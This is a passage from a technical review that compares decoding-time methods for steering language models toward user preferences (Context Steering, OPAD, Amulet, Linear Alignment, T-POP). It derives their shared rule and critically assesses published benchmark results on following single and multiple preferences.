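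The result for Llama 3.2 1B is harder to reconcile with that condition. The prompt slightly lowered the scores for all four preferences, yet amplifying its effect raised them all. Perhaps the prompt shifted the probabilities in a useful direction but too weakly to improve the finished answers, or perhaps the reward model can't reliably detect differences of one or two hundredths.

Among the Llama 2 models, the gain over the prompt shows no trend with size. All three ended within about 0.02 of one another, although the 70-billion-parameter model is ten times the size of the smallest. These are all old models, and none of them reasons before answering.

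### Learning from the user's choices

Several newer methods do receive feedback during use. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) lists learning from a user's interactions as one of two existing ways to personalize by using more computation after training. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares such a method directly with Amulet.

In T-POP, the user picks the better of two answers to each question and never has to state a preference. The program then trains a small reward network on all of that user's choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. When the program writes the next answer, it adds the network's reward for each candidate token to the token's ordinary probability. It considers only the 40 most likely tokens for each of the two answers, which keeps out most nonsense.

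If both answers followed the current reward, the network might learn very little from the user's choice between them. The second answer therefore gets a bonus for tokens whose reward is still uncertain. Methods that learn by offering pairs in this way are called duelling bandits. T-POP leaves the language model's weights unchanged but trains a reward model along the way, so it is not strictly training-free, although Qu and colleagues use the term.

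On average over four preferences, T-POP's reward-model scores were 28% higher than Amulet's on Qwen2 7B and 20% higher on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B the two were almost level, at 0.535 and 0.533. On that model, with a preference for concise answers, T-POP scored 0.56 after five feedback choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end, while Amulet scored 0.67 from one sentence and no choices. In the learning curves for this preference, T-POP reached its best scores after 40 to 60 choices.

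GPT-4o made those choices after Qu and colleagues told it exactly which quality to look for. When they reversed 30% of the choices at random, the final score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. But random errors are probably easier to cope with than the choices of a real person whose taste depends on the question. A user who can say "be concise" also has little reason to read dozens of pairs of answers. This kind of feedback should be most useful for preferences that people recognise but can't put into words, and one-word targets don't test those.

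Amulet needs only a new preference prompt to adapt to a new user, so Qu and colleagues are mistaken when they justify T-POP's slower writing partly by saying that Amulet would need retraining. But Amulet relies on the prompt alone, so it cannot correct itself when the prompt describes the user badly, as with the nursery teacher whose question mentioned toddlers. T-POP could learn from her choices that she wants an explanation written for an adult.

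The theory behind T-POP is also incomplete. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) finds that learning to choose text token by token can, in general, become exponentially harder as answers get longer. Qu and colleagues cite that paper's guarantee for a narrower case, where the reward is linear and differences between two answers shrink as they share more text. The guarantee does not directly apply to T-POP because its reward is a neural network.

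Other work uses live feedback to train the language model instead of keeping it frozen. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), each round provides a new choice between two answers, and the program uses it to adjust the model's weights.

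## Are these different methods, and which works best for one preference?

Context Steering, OPAD and Amulet are derived differently, but their published equations reduce to the same rule for choosing the next token. Linear Alignment also follows this rule, with a strength that varies from token to token. We derived these results ourselves from the published equations, so released code that departs from those equations could behave differently.

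### The common rule

In logarithms, the rule is

log q(a) = log p_c(a) + γ · d(a) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Context Steering, from He and colleagues, is this rule with γ = λ. OPAD is the same rule with γ = 1/β, since the previous token's log ratio cancels.

Amulet takes more algebra because it updates the distribution repeatedly. Suppose the distribution at iteration i has the form

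log π_i = log p_c + c_i · d + constant

for some number c_i. This is true at the start, with c_1 = 0. The utility in Zhang and colleagues' formula is α(log π_i − log p_0). Since log p_c − log p_0 is d, the utility equals α(1 + c_i) · d plus a constant. Substituting this into their update leaves log p_c with a coefficient of exactly 1, and gives d the coefficient

c_(t+1) = [ ηα · Σ (1 + c_i) + c_t ] / (tλη + 1)

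where the sum runs over i from 1 to t. The new distribution has the same form as the old one, so every later distribution does too. Amulet is therefore the common rule with γ equal to the last c.

With the default settings α = λ = 2 and η = 10, c rises to 0.95 after the first update, then to 1.46 and 1.80. After that, the t-th update adds about 1/t, so c keeps growing, but more slowly. It is about 3.5 at the 20th distribution, 4.6 at the 60th and 5.1 at the 100th. Doubling the number of iterations adds about 0.7.

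The sequence depends only on the settings, not on the question, preference or position in the answer, so a program could skip the loop and multiply d by 4.63 to get the 60th distribution directly. If Amulet stops at that distribution and Context Steering uses λ = 4.63, the two should write the same answer word for word when given the same random numbers, apart from rounding errors.

The long-run behaviour depends on the ratio r = α/λ. When r is below 1, the strength γ settles at r/(1 − r), which is 1 for α = 2 and λ = 4. OPAD reaches the same distribution in one step with β = 1. With α = 2 and λ = 1, γ rises by nearly 2 at each update and passes 100 before the 60th distribution.

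The learning rate η has little effect on the strength at the default ratio. Changing it from 2 to 20 alters the strength by less than 0.2 at any iteration, so it does not explain the sharp early rise in Zhang and colleagues' scores. Either the chart's scale makes a small difference look large, or their program does something the formula does not describe.

The methods coincide because OPAD and Amulet both reward a multiple of the log ratio and penalise KL divergence from the prompted distribution. Repeating the update therefore only moves the distribution further in the same direction. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection that Linear Alignment's single update is too basic.

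### Linear Alignment's varying strength

Gao and colleagues' algorithm takes a step of fixed size s along the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits. If L is the length of that difference, the equivalent strength is

γ = s/L when the step starts from the prompted logits

γ = s/L − 1 when it starts from the unprompted logits

The only difference from the common rule is that γ changes from token to token, because L does. A token's log probability still changes in proportion to its log ratio, and the step still pushes the answer in the same direction as Context Steering does.

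The paper's derivation implies that the step starts from the unprompted logits, but one of its charts suggests that it starts from the prompted ones. The chart plots Mistral 7B's accuracy on Personal Preference Eval, the four-option test, against the step size. With a step of zero from the unprompted logits, the model would have no information about the user, who is chosen at random from four, so its accuracy would be 25%. But the chart's accuracy axis starts at roughly two-thirds, and Gao and colleagues say that zero represents normal inference. In this test, the program probably started from the prompted logits, unless they took the zero point from a separate run. A step from there can't steer less than a plain prompt does, which weakens one possible explanation for OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment on role-playing.

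It is also unclear whether the program divides by the length. L combines the changes in every token's logit, including the tens of thousands that have no chance of coming next. If 32,000 logits each changed by 0.1, L would be about 18, and a step of 3 from the prompted logits would be a strength of only 0.17. L also grows if the preference text raises every logit by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Yet accuracy peaked near a step of 3, and Linear Alignment gained 11 percentage points on this test with Mistral. The chart calls the setting a "ratio", which would suit a plain multiplier better than a fixed length. If the program does use a plain multiplier, Linear Alignment is the same method as Context Steering.

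Accuracy changed little as the step grew from 3 to 8, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But the model only picked one of four options in this test, so it could not produce the garbled text that strong steering can cause in a long answer.

### The published settings on one scale

The common rule makes it possible to compare how hard each team steered.

| Method | Equivalent γ | Values its developers used or recommend |
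|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Context Steering | λ | −4 to 4 |
| OPAD | 1/β | 0.5 for personalized tasks, 1 for general ones |
| Amulet | c at the last iteration | about 4.2 to 4.9 for the 40 to 80 iterations that usually scored best |
| Linear Alignment | s/L or s/L − 1 | varies with each token |

Amulet's best-scoring range lies just above the limit that He and colleagues set because their answers began to become incoherent. This may be why one of Amulet's answers contained the non-word "unwavelmable". That range is also about nine times the strength that Zhu and colleagues chose for role-playing, where even a strength of 2 made the answers worse.

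These figures do not necessarily conflict. The total change is γ times d, and a one-word preference such as "creative" may shift the probabilities much less than OPAD's long role descriptions do. The KL divergence between the steered and prompted distributions would be a better way to compare how far two settings move the output.

### The best next token and the best answer

All these methods choose the best distribution for the next token, which is not the same as choosing the best answer. Gao and colleagues start their derivation from the reward of the whole answer, but they replace the gradient with the difference between two next-token distributions, which omits the later rewards.

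To steer whole answers instead, a program would give each complete answer y a probability proportional to

p_c(y) · ( p_c(y) / p_0(y) )^γ

In this invented example, the toddler's explanation can begin with "Imagine" or "Force", and both openings are equally likely with and without the preference. "Force" always leads to the textbook definition. "Imagine" leads to either a toy car or an abstract object, and the preference makes the toy car much more likely. The last two columns use γ = 1.

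| Answer | Without preference | With preference | Steered token by token | Steered as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine a toy car… | 5% | 30% | 48% | 75% |
| Imagine an object… | 45% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Force equals… | 50% | 50% | 50% | 21% |

At the first token both log ratios are zero, so the token-by-token rule leaves the chance of "Force" at 50%. If the answer starts with "Force", later steering can't bring in the toy car. Steering whole answers raises the chance of "Imagine" to 79%, because only that opening leads to the toy car.

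The difference comes from the normalising constant Z, which the token-by-token program recalculates at every position. Z is 1 after "Force" and 3.78 after "Imagine", because the preference strongly affects what follows "Imagine". Dividing by Z removes the extra weight that "Imagine" should have received for making the toy car possible. With a positive γ, Z is largest where the prompted and unprompted runs differ most, so the token-by-token rule gives too little weight to openings that make it possible to serve the preference later.

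A program can correct for this without training by writing many answers token by token, multiplying the values of Z along each one, and picking an answer at random using these products as weights. With enough answers, the result approaches whole-answer steering, but generating the discarded drafts takes extra compute. Chen and colleagues trained the reward model in PAD, which provides this kind of look-ahead without the drafts.

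Optimising whole answers wouldn't necessarily please the user more. The log ratio rewards signs of the preference, so a more thorough search could find answers that mention toddlers at every opportunity. A program that looks only one token ahead is less able to exploit this weakness. The difference also matters more for some preferences than for others. An answer can be made cheerful almost word by word, but an explanation that ends in a joke needs the right set-up several sentences earlier.

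Zhang and colleagues tested one form of look-ahead, beam search, which keeps several partial answers and continues those with the highest total probability. With 16 beams and the preference in the prompt, it raised average reward-model scores by at most 0.03 over ordinary prompting. For Llama 3.1 8B and the preference "creative", the average went from 0.34 to 0.35, while Linear Alignment reached 0.43. This is weak evidence about whole-answer steering, because the search favored answers that were likely under the prompted model and did not use the log ratio.

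### OPAD against its rivals

Zhu and colleagues' clearest tests of a single preference are their role-playing tasks, which use the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) questions. Llama 3 70B judged OPAD's answers against those of each other method on 400 questions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons OPAD won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | Against a preference prompt | Against Linear Alignment | Against Self-CD |
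|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 30.3 / 22.8 | 38.0 / 20.3 | 35.3 / 34.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.0 / 7.5 | 35.5 / 19.5 | 39.5 / 35.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.5 / 15.3 | 30.8 / 24.3 | 45.3 / 29.8 |
| Vicuna 33B | 39.5 / 12.5 | 25.3 / 21.8 | 30.5 / 29.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.8 / 12.0 | 25.5 / 19.5 | 28.8 / 31.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.5 / 11.0 | 17.5 / 16.0 | 23.3 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 / 15.0 | 20.0 / 17.5 | 31.0 / 21.0 |

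OPAD beat the plain prompt on every model, and the margin is too large to attribute to chance on all but Pythia. Its leads over Linear Alignment are much smaller. With 400 questions, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead below roughly 7 points could easily be due to chance. That includes the leads on Vicuna 33B (3.5 points), Vicuna 13B and all three Llama models. OPAD has a clear advantage over Linear Alignment only on Pythia and Vicuna 7B.

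The number of ties also suggests that OPAD and Linear Alignment produce similar answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the judge called two-thirds of the comparisons between them ties. When it compared OPAD's answers with ones written without any preference, only a fifth were ties.

Self-CD, the competing method in the last column, adds a multiple of the difference between the two runs to the prompted run. If the formula used log probabilities, it would be the common rule, and at a strength of 0.5 it would be identical to OPAD. Zhu and colleagues write it with ordinary probabilities, so it is similar to the common rule but not the same. In the toddler's heavy box example, a strength of 1 would give "force" 20%, "push" 50% and "shove" 30%, compared with 22%, 44% and 33% under the common rule. Using ordinary probabilities also stops a very rare token from gaining much, since the difference between two tiny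 probabilities is tiny. At high strengths, though, the formula produces negative numbers, which the program has to remove.

The difference between OPAD and Self-CD was within the margin of chance on five of the seven models, and OPAD was clearly ahead on the other two, Vicuna 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is roughly what one would expect from two versions of the same contrast run at different strengths.

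The prompt accounts for much of the improvement over an unsteered answer. Against answers written with no stated preference, OPAD won 72.5% of comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and lost 12.0%. When the prompt for the competing answers also included the role description, OPAD's lead fell from about 60 percentage points to 20. Five worked examples helped little on Vicuna 7B. OPAD won 74.0% of comparisons against answers written with those examples and lost 8.5%, almost the same as its 74.8% and 7.0% against answers written with no stated preference.

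On Pythia, OPAD lost to answers without any preference by 30.8% to 26.3%. The gap could be chance, but there is no sign that steering helped this model adopt the role. Zhu and colleagues conclude that OPAD works best on mid-sized models, because smaller ones lack the necessary ability and larger ones already follow the prompt well. The Vicuna results fit this, as OPAD's lead over the prompt shrinks from 49 to 31 to 27 points as the model grows. The Llama results do not show the same pattern, with leads of 29, 14 and 20 points, the largest on the smallest model. In Gao and colleagues' indirect comparison, the benefit of amplification also did not decline up to 72 billion weights.

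### Amulet's 64 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet in 64 settings, combining four models, four sets of questions and four preferences. Amulet had the highest reward-model score in 75% of the settings, Linear Alignment in 20%, and beam search or the plain prompt in the rest.

Counting firsts hides the size of the differences. The table averages the published scores over the 16 settings for each model.

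| Model | No preference | Preference prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Amulet beat Linear Alignment by a large margin only on Llama 3.1 8B, where it came first in all 16 settings. The two scored almost the same on Mistral and Qwen2. In a separate test of larger Llama 2 models, Amulet led Linear Alignment by about 0.04 at 13 billion weights and 0.03 at 70 billion.

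Amulet also did worse than a plain prompt more often than Linear Alignment did. To two decimal places, Linear Alignment scored above the prompt in 61 of the 64 settings and below it in one, while Amulet scored above it in 57 and below it in three. All four losses were on Qwen2 7B with the preference "verbose". There, Amulet's average of 0.30 was lower even than the 0.31 for answers with no preference, and on the Personal Preference Eval questions it scored 0.28 against 0.31. Amulet may steer harder, which would explain both its larger gains and its more frequent failures.

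Amulet was weakest overall on the "verbose" preference, scoring highest in half of the settings, compared with 94% for "creative". The log ratio may raise showy words more readily than it adds useful detail. The reward model may also penalize long answers, since every method scored low on this preference.

GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons and the reward model's scores both favored Amulet over a plain prompt on average, but they differed on other results. On the Personal Preference Eval questions with Qwen2 7B, Amulet and its closest rival, Linear Alignment, had almost identical average reward-model scores, yet GPT-4o preferred Amulet's answers 62% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked Amulet's performance on "verbose" above its performance on "concise", the reverse of the reward model's order.

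### How reliable are the comparisons?

Each team tested its own method and examined steering strength on questions that also appear in its main results. For instance, Zhang and colleagues tuned Amulet on one of the 64 combinations they then counted. A strength chosen this way may look better than it would on new questions.

The comparisons also don't match the competing methods' steering strength, which is a serious problem when the methods share a rule. If one team ran Context Steering at λ = 1 and another ran it at λ = 4, one version would probably win, but both would still be the same method. Amulet's lead on Llama 3.1 8B could also come from a difference in strength. Neither Zhu's team nor Zhang's lists Context Steering among its baselines, and neither compares OPAD with Amulet.

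The choice of judge can change the result by more than the gap between methods. Zhu and colleagues compared methods for general helpfulness on Vicuna 7B twice, once with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and once with Llama 3 70B. OPAD's lead over a prompt with five worked examples was 7.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3 with Llama 3 70B, while its lead over Self-CD shrank from 12.8 points to 3.5. The two sets of comparisons may have used different samples of questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point change. That change is larger than OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment on the DSP questions, which was never more than 18 points.

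The reward model that Zhang and colleagues used is a doubtful measure for a different reason. They could not find one trained on the preferences they were testing, so they used the instruction-following score from ArmoRM-8B, a general model that was near the top of a public ranking of reward models at the time. A high score may only mean that an answer follows instructions well in general, not that it is as creative or uplifting as the user wanted. Human ratings would help settle this, but raters judged general helpfulness for Linear Alignment and only how personalized the answers were for Context Steering.

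Re-runs by rival teams are the closest these papers come to independent replication. Zhang and colleagues had no incentive to make Linear Alignment look good, but it beat the plain prompt on all four models in their tests, which used preferences and a scoring method that Gao and colleagues had not used. Zhu and colleagues found a similar benefit from their own version of the rule, with longer prompts and a different judge. Because the methods are so closely related, these results support one another, and they are good evidence that amplifying a preference usually makes small open models follow it more closely than just stating it in the prompt.

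These results are much weaker evidence for any one version of the rule. OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment is clear on only two of seven models, and Amulet's is large on only one of four. The models are also small and at least two years old, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models that follow a plain prompt more fully.

For a single preference, someone with access to the model's probabilities has little reason to choose anything more complicated than Context Steering, which has one setting and can reproduce OPAD and Amulet exactly. They should first write the best prompt they can, then try several strengths on sample questions, starting low if the prompt is long or forceful. A fair comparison of the published methods could similarly run the common rule at a range of strengths and Linear Alignment at a range of step sizes, choose the best setting for each on one set of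 questions, and ask people to compare the answers on another. That would show whether a fixed step has any advantage over a fixed multiplier, which is the only real difference between these methods.

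## Why do several preferences at once cause trouble?

The comparisons so far mostly involve one preference at a time. But a parent who asks about Newton's second law may want an answer that is simple, short, cheerful and accurate. Any method is limited first by whether one answer can meet all four preferences.

### Compatible, competing and contradictory preferences

The preferences "use simple words" and "give an example with toys" are compatible because one answer can fully satisfy both. If the answer has no example with toys, the model has missed a preference it could have met.

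A preference for concise answers can conflict with a preference for informative ones, because beyond some point more of one quality means less of the other. Suppose a judge scores four answers from 1 to 5 on each quality.

| Answer | Concise | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5 | 2 |
| Tight paragraph | 4 | 4 |
| Full page | 1 | 5 |
| Rambling paragraph | 3 | 3 |

If these are the only possible answers, the first three form the Pareto front, the set of achievable outcomes in which no preference can be satisfied better without satisfying another less. The rambling paragraph is not on the front, because the tight paragraph beats it on both scores. Preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, determine which point on the front is best. With equal weights, the tight paragraph has the highest weighted score, at 4. With a weight of 0.9 on conciseness, the single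 sentence scores highest, at 4.7. A method can therefore fail by producing an answer off the front, or by producing one on the front that suits someone else's weights.

Some preferences contradict each other, such as formal and informal. If they are exact opposites on a scale of 1 to 5, an answer that scores 5 for formality scores 1 for informality, and one in the middle scores 3 for both. The average is 3 whatever the model writes, so a method can only choose a compromise. Judging by the lower score favours the middle, but a user might prefer either extreme to a letter that mixes formal phrasing with slang. Sometimes the user can remove the contradiction by asking for a formal letter and an informal covering note.

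### What happens as instructions accumulate

Most of the evidence on prompts with many requirements comes from instructions that are easier to check than preferences. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given 500, the best model included 68% of them. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o exponentially.

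Those limits are already out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It had to enlarge the vocabulary because new models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half the words in a list of 2,000.

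Required words are an easy test, though. Including "customer" doesn't make it harder to include "revenue", and using each word once is enough. But a preference for simple language applies to every sentence and limits how the model can satisfy the other preferences.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used more restrictive instructions, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. She gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions at a time and checked every answer with a program. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the instructions less than half the time once it was given seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer instructions.

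Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07, so small failure rates compound. A model that meets each instruction 90% of the time will meet four independent instructions at once 66% of the time, and ten 35% of the time. In Vasileva's data, each added instruction also lowered the success rate on individual instructions by about 8% of its previous value. Asking the models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct themselves or retry delayed the collapse by only one or two instructions.

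The same compounding appears with instructions that are closer to personal preferences. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with requirements such as a tone, an audience or a persona, and used three LLM judges to check whether the models met them. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. They met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. The success rate on individual requirements stayed between 84% and 93% however many there were, so the drop came mostly from having more chances to miss one.

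*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) tested some of the newest models and found that how much of a document an instruction covered mattered more than how many instructions there were. Each instruction applied either to one section or to the whole document. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.94 out of 1 with section-level instructions and 0.66 with whole-document ones, although the whole-document tasks contained far fewer instructions in total. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. No model exceeded 0.85 on either set of whole-document tasks.

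This result is discouraging because preferences usually apply to the whole answer. It is also a little strange, since the small GPT-5 nano averaged 0.71 on the whole-document tasks, better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The low scores may be partly due to the LLM judge, which agreed only moderately with human annotations, or to instructions that make little sense for a whole document.

When a model drops an instruction, the user may not notice. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* gives an example from a 2026 benchmark of stacked prompts, in which a model given eight instructions left four unmet without any error or warning. Which instructions a model drops can depend on their order. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed instructions near the start of a list more reliably, while Gemini and Claude models did better with later ones. Vasileva shuffled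 her instructions and found almost no effect of position, so the effect may depend on the task. Where position does matter, the order of a user's preferences affects how reliably the model follows each one, even if the user didn't mean to rank them.

A random list of demands can become contradictory as it grows. Vasileva used a program to reject sets of instructions that could not all be met, and it rejected about 32% of random sets of four and 98% of random sets of twelve. Her instructions were unusually exact, and a preference such as a cheerful tone leaves more room for compromise than a required word count. Xu and colleagues also tried to exclude impossible combinations, keeping a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts.

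### One log ratio for every preference

Context Steering, OPAD and Amulet can all handle several preferences joined into one preference prompt. Each candidate token then gets one log ratio, d, for the joined text. Luo and colleagues argue that these methods cannot use this single ratio to track or compensate for a neglected preference.

A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose the user wants an answer to be cheerful and concise, and the model responds mostly to "cheerful". The joined prompt has 90% of the effect that "cheerful" would have alone and 10% of the effect of "concise":

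d(joined) = 0.9 · d(cheerful) + 0.1 · d(concise)

Real prompts may not combine this neatly, but the common steering rule would multiply whatever combination the model produced. Amplification widens the gap between the two effects but keeps their ratio the same. At a strength of γ = 1, the effects become 1.8 for "cheerful" and 0.2 for "concise". Giving "concise" the full effect it would have alone takes γ = 9, which applies "cheerful" at nine times its normal effect.

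The program can't detect the imbalance from the joined signal either. If "Whee" has a log ratio of 1, "cheerful" might contribute 1 and "concise" 0, or "cheerful" might contribute 2 and "concise" −1. Summing the log ratios over the whole answer doesn't help, because a long string of jokes could have a high total without being concise. To separate the contributions, the program would have to run the model with each preference alone, as MATO, Luo and colleagues' own method, does.

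Writing weights into the prompt doesn't solve this. Luo and colleagues' prompt template labels each preference with a weight, such as "weight: 0.8", and instructs the model to attend to each in proportion. The model processes that number as ordinary text. It may have learned that 0.8 means "mostly", but nothing in the decoding procedure makes a preference labelled 0.8 count four times as much as one labelled 0.2. Amplification then exaggerates the labels' effect, whether or not it matches the intended weights.

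A capable model might balance the preferences without the decoding program's help, because it recomputes the prompted distribution for every token based on the answer so far. If three sentences have been cheerful but long-winded, a good model can make the fourth one short, and amplification would then strengthen that correction. A joined prompt also lets the model use the preferences in combination. For example, "concise" and "for an expert" together suggest technical terms, perhaps more strongly than either would alone. The one-signal argument therefore shows that the decoding program can't identify a neglected preference, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model neglects one in the first place.

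### The Multifaceted benchmark

Luo and colleagues tested this on Multifaceted, a set of 945 requests from Lee and colleagues' work on system messages. Each request comes with four equally weighted preferences, covering style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and harmlessness, which includes accuracy and cultural sensitivity. For example, one user planning a trip to Okinawa wants an immersive description, is new to the island, wants unusual activities, and wants suggestions that are culturally sensitive and sustainable.

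In the published examples, each request has one preference of each type, so a request would not ask for both a formal and an informal style. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model neglects compatible or competing preferences.

GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on one preference at a time, using a written rubric. The table gives the average of the four scores, followed by the average of each answer's lowest score. The last column shows the results of repeating the Llama 3.1 8B test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

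| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 2.58 / 1.49 | 2.78 / 1.69 | 3.66 / 2.34 | 3.36 / 2.04 | 2.88 / 1.76 |
| Preference prompt | 2.78 / 1.64 | 3.07 / 2.00 | 4.19 / 3.23 | 3.97 / 2.96 | 3.39 / 2.32 |
| Linear Alignment | 2.80 / 1.76 | 2.78 / 2.11 | 4.19 / 3.31 | 3.87 / 2.98 | 3.29 / 2.22 |
| Context Steering | 2.59 / 1.64 | 2.34 / 1.60 | 4.00 / 3.13 | 3.52 / 2.63 | 3.01 / 2.02 |
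| Amulet | 2.31 / 1.46 | 2.06 / 1.42 | 3.79 / 2.94 | 2.92 / 2.07 | 2.59 / 1.74 |
| OPAD | 2.97 / 1.80 | 2.99 / 1.88 | 4.28 / 3.39 | 4.03 / 3.10 | 3.40 / 2.33 |

On the two 8B models, the plain prompt provided most of the improvement over an answer written with no stated preference. OPAD added a further 0.09 to the average score on Qwen3 8B and 0.06 on Llama 3.1 8B. Luo and colleagues report no margins of error, but if scores vary by about one point from answer to answer, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 0.09 between two methods. In the second judge's scores, OPAD and the prompt were level on Llama 3.1 8B, and slightly fewer OPAD answers scored at least 3 on every preference (39% against 42%).

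This is a much weaker result than in role-playing, where each prompt described a single role and OPAD clearly beat a plain prompt. Linear Alignment did no better on average than the prompt on Qwen3 8B and did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, while Context Steering and Amulet did worse than the prompt on every model. Amplifying a preference usually helped when it was the only one in the prompt but mostly stopped helping when there were four.

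The Okinawa request is an example of an unbalanced gain. With the plain prompt, the answer scored 3 for style, 2 for background knowledge, and 1 each for informativeness and harmlessness. OPAD raised the style score to 4 and left the other three unchanged. The OPAD answer described the island as "nestled in the heart of East Asia" and recommended a temple whose name appears to be invented. We would expect this pattern from the one-signal argument, but Luo and colleagues chose the example to show their own method's advantage.

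The full results don't show that pattern consistently. On both 8B models, OPAD raised the lowest score by more than it raised the average. On Llama 3.2 1B, Linear Alignment had a lower average than the prompt, but its lowest score was higher, so its answers were more even. Luo and colleagues suggest that a combined signal can mislead small models, which fits OPAD's lower scores on Llama 3.2 1B. But OPAD clearly beat the prompt on Qwen3 0.6B, an even smaller model.

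The test may also have been unfair to the four decoding methods, since none was designed for several preferences. Luo and colleagues, who were comparing these methods with their own, adapted them by joining the preferences into one prompt and modified the published code where necessary. If they kept a strength that suited a short, single preference, it may have been too high for four sentences of instructions.

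The choice of judge changed the scores but not the general order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower scores than GPT-4o throughout, but both ranked Amulet last on all four models. Xu and colleagues also found that their three judges' scores for the same answers differed by several points, while their rankings of the models barely differed. The absolute scores deserve less trust than the rankings. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a judge model passed 66% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same instructions passed 21%.

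### Does a capable model balance the preferences itself?

If capable models balance preferences well, the gap between the average and lowest scores should shrink as models grow. With the plain prompt, the gap was 1.14 on Qwen3 0.6B and 0.96 on Qwen3 8B. In a separate test by Luo and colleagues on Qwen3 32B, it was only 0.32 (average 4.24, lowest 3.92). That result is the best evidence that a capable model can balance several preferences.

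The figure for the 32B model looks a little odd. Its average is barely higher than the 8B model's, and 22% of its answers still scored 2 or less on at least one preference. For the answers' lowest scores to average 3.92 overall, those of the remaining answers must average about 4.5. This is possible, but only if almost every answer either failed on at least one preference or did very well on all of them.

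OPAD still improved the 32B model, raising the average score to 4.57 and the lowest to 4.02. So even a model that balanced its preferences fairly well could have followed them more fully. The average rose more than the lowest score, as one would expect if amplification mainly strengthened the preferences the model was already following. But with the 8B model, the lowest score rose more than the average, so the 32B result alone is not enough to confirm this explanation.

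Results from frontier models partly support both sides. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* found that rewriting a crowded prompt into a clearer structure helped weak models a lot but did nothing for strong ones, or made them slightly worse, presumably because strong models organise the instructions themselves. But the best model in the ComplexIF tests, where tasks had about seven requirements on average, missed at least one requirement about tone, audience or similar matters in roughly a quarter of tasks. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also written the tasks and served as one of the judges, so its true failure rate may be higher.

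A capable model can therefore follow a few compatible preferences well when they are combined in one prompt, but it still misses some, and the program cannot detect which ones.

### From two preferences to ten

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of preferences per request. They don't name the model they used for this test, but its scores with four preferences are close to those of Qwen3 8B.

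| Number of preferences | Preference prompt | OPAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

These are averages per preference, so the fall means the typical preference was served less well, not just that occasional misses compounded. In ComplexIF, by contrast, the success rate on individual requirements hardly changed as more were added.

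Part of the explanation may be that the ComplexIF tasks were known to be solvable, while Luo and colleagues sampled extra preferences at random and mention no check for contradictions. The benchmark they used has only four types of preference, so any set of more than four must include at least two of the same type. The style preferences include formal and informal, and concise and verbose. The background preferences range from beginner to expert, and one answer can't suit both perfectly.

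Scores drop most between four and six preferences, where such clashes become more likely. They also fell sharply for MATO, which gives each preference its own signal. Combining preferences into one signal therefore can't explain the whole decline, and some of it probably reflects combinations that no method could satisfy. A smaller model's limited ability to follow long lists could explain more of it.

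OPAD's lead over prompting peaked at 0.14 with six preferences and shrank to 0.02 with ten. Perhaps the joined log ratio contains less useful information when many preferences conflict. If "formal" raises a token's log probability by as much as "informal" lowers it, the two effects cancel and OPAD has no difference to amplify for that token.

### Weights that the model only reads

Luo and colleagues tested whether users could control the balance between two preferences, helpfulness and humour, on requests from a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. They lowered the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, gave humour the remaining weight, and wrote each pair of weights into the prompt. Two reward models then scored the answers for helpfulness and humour.

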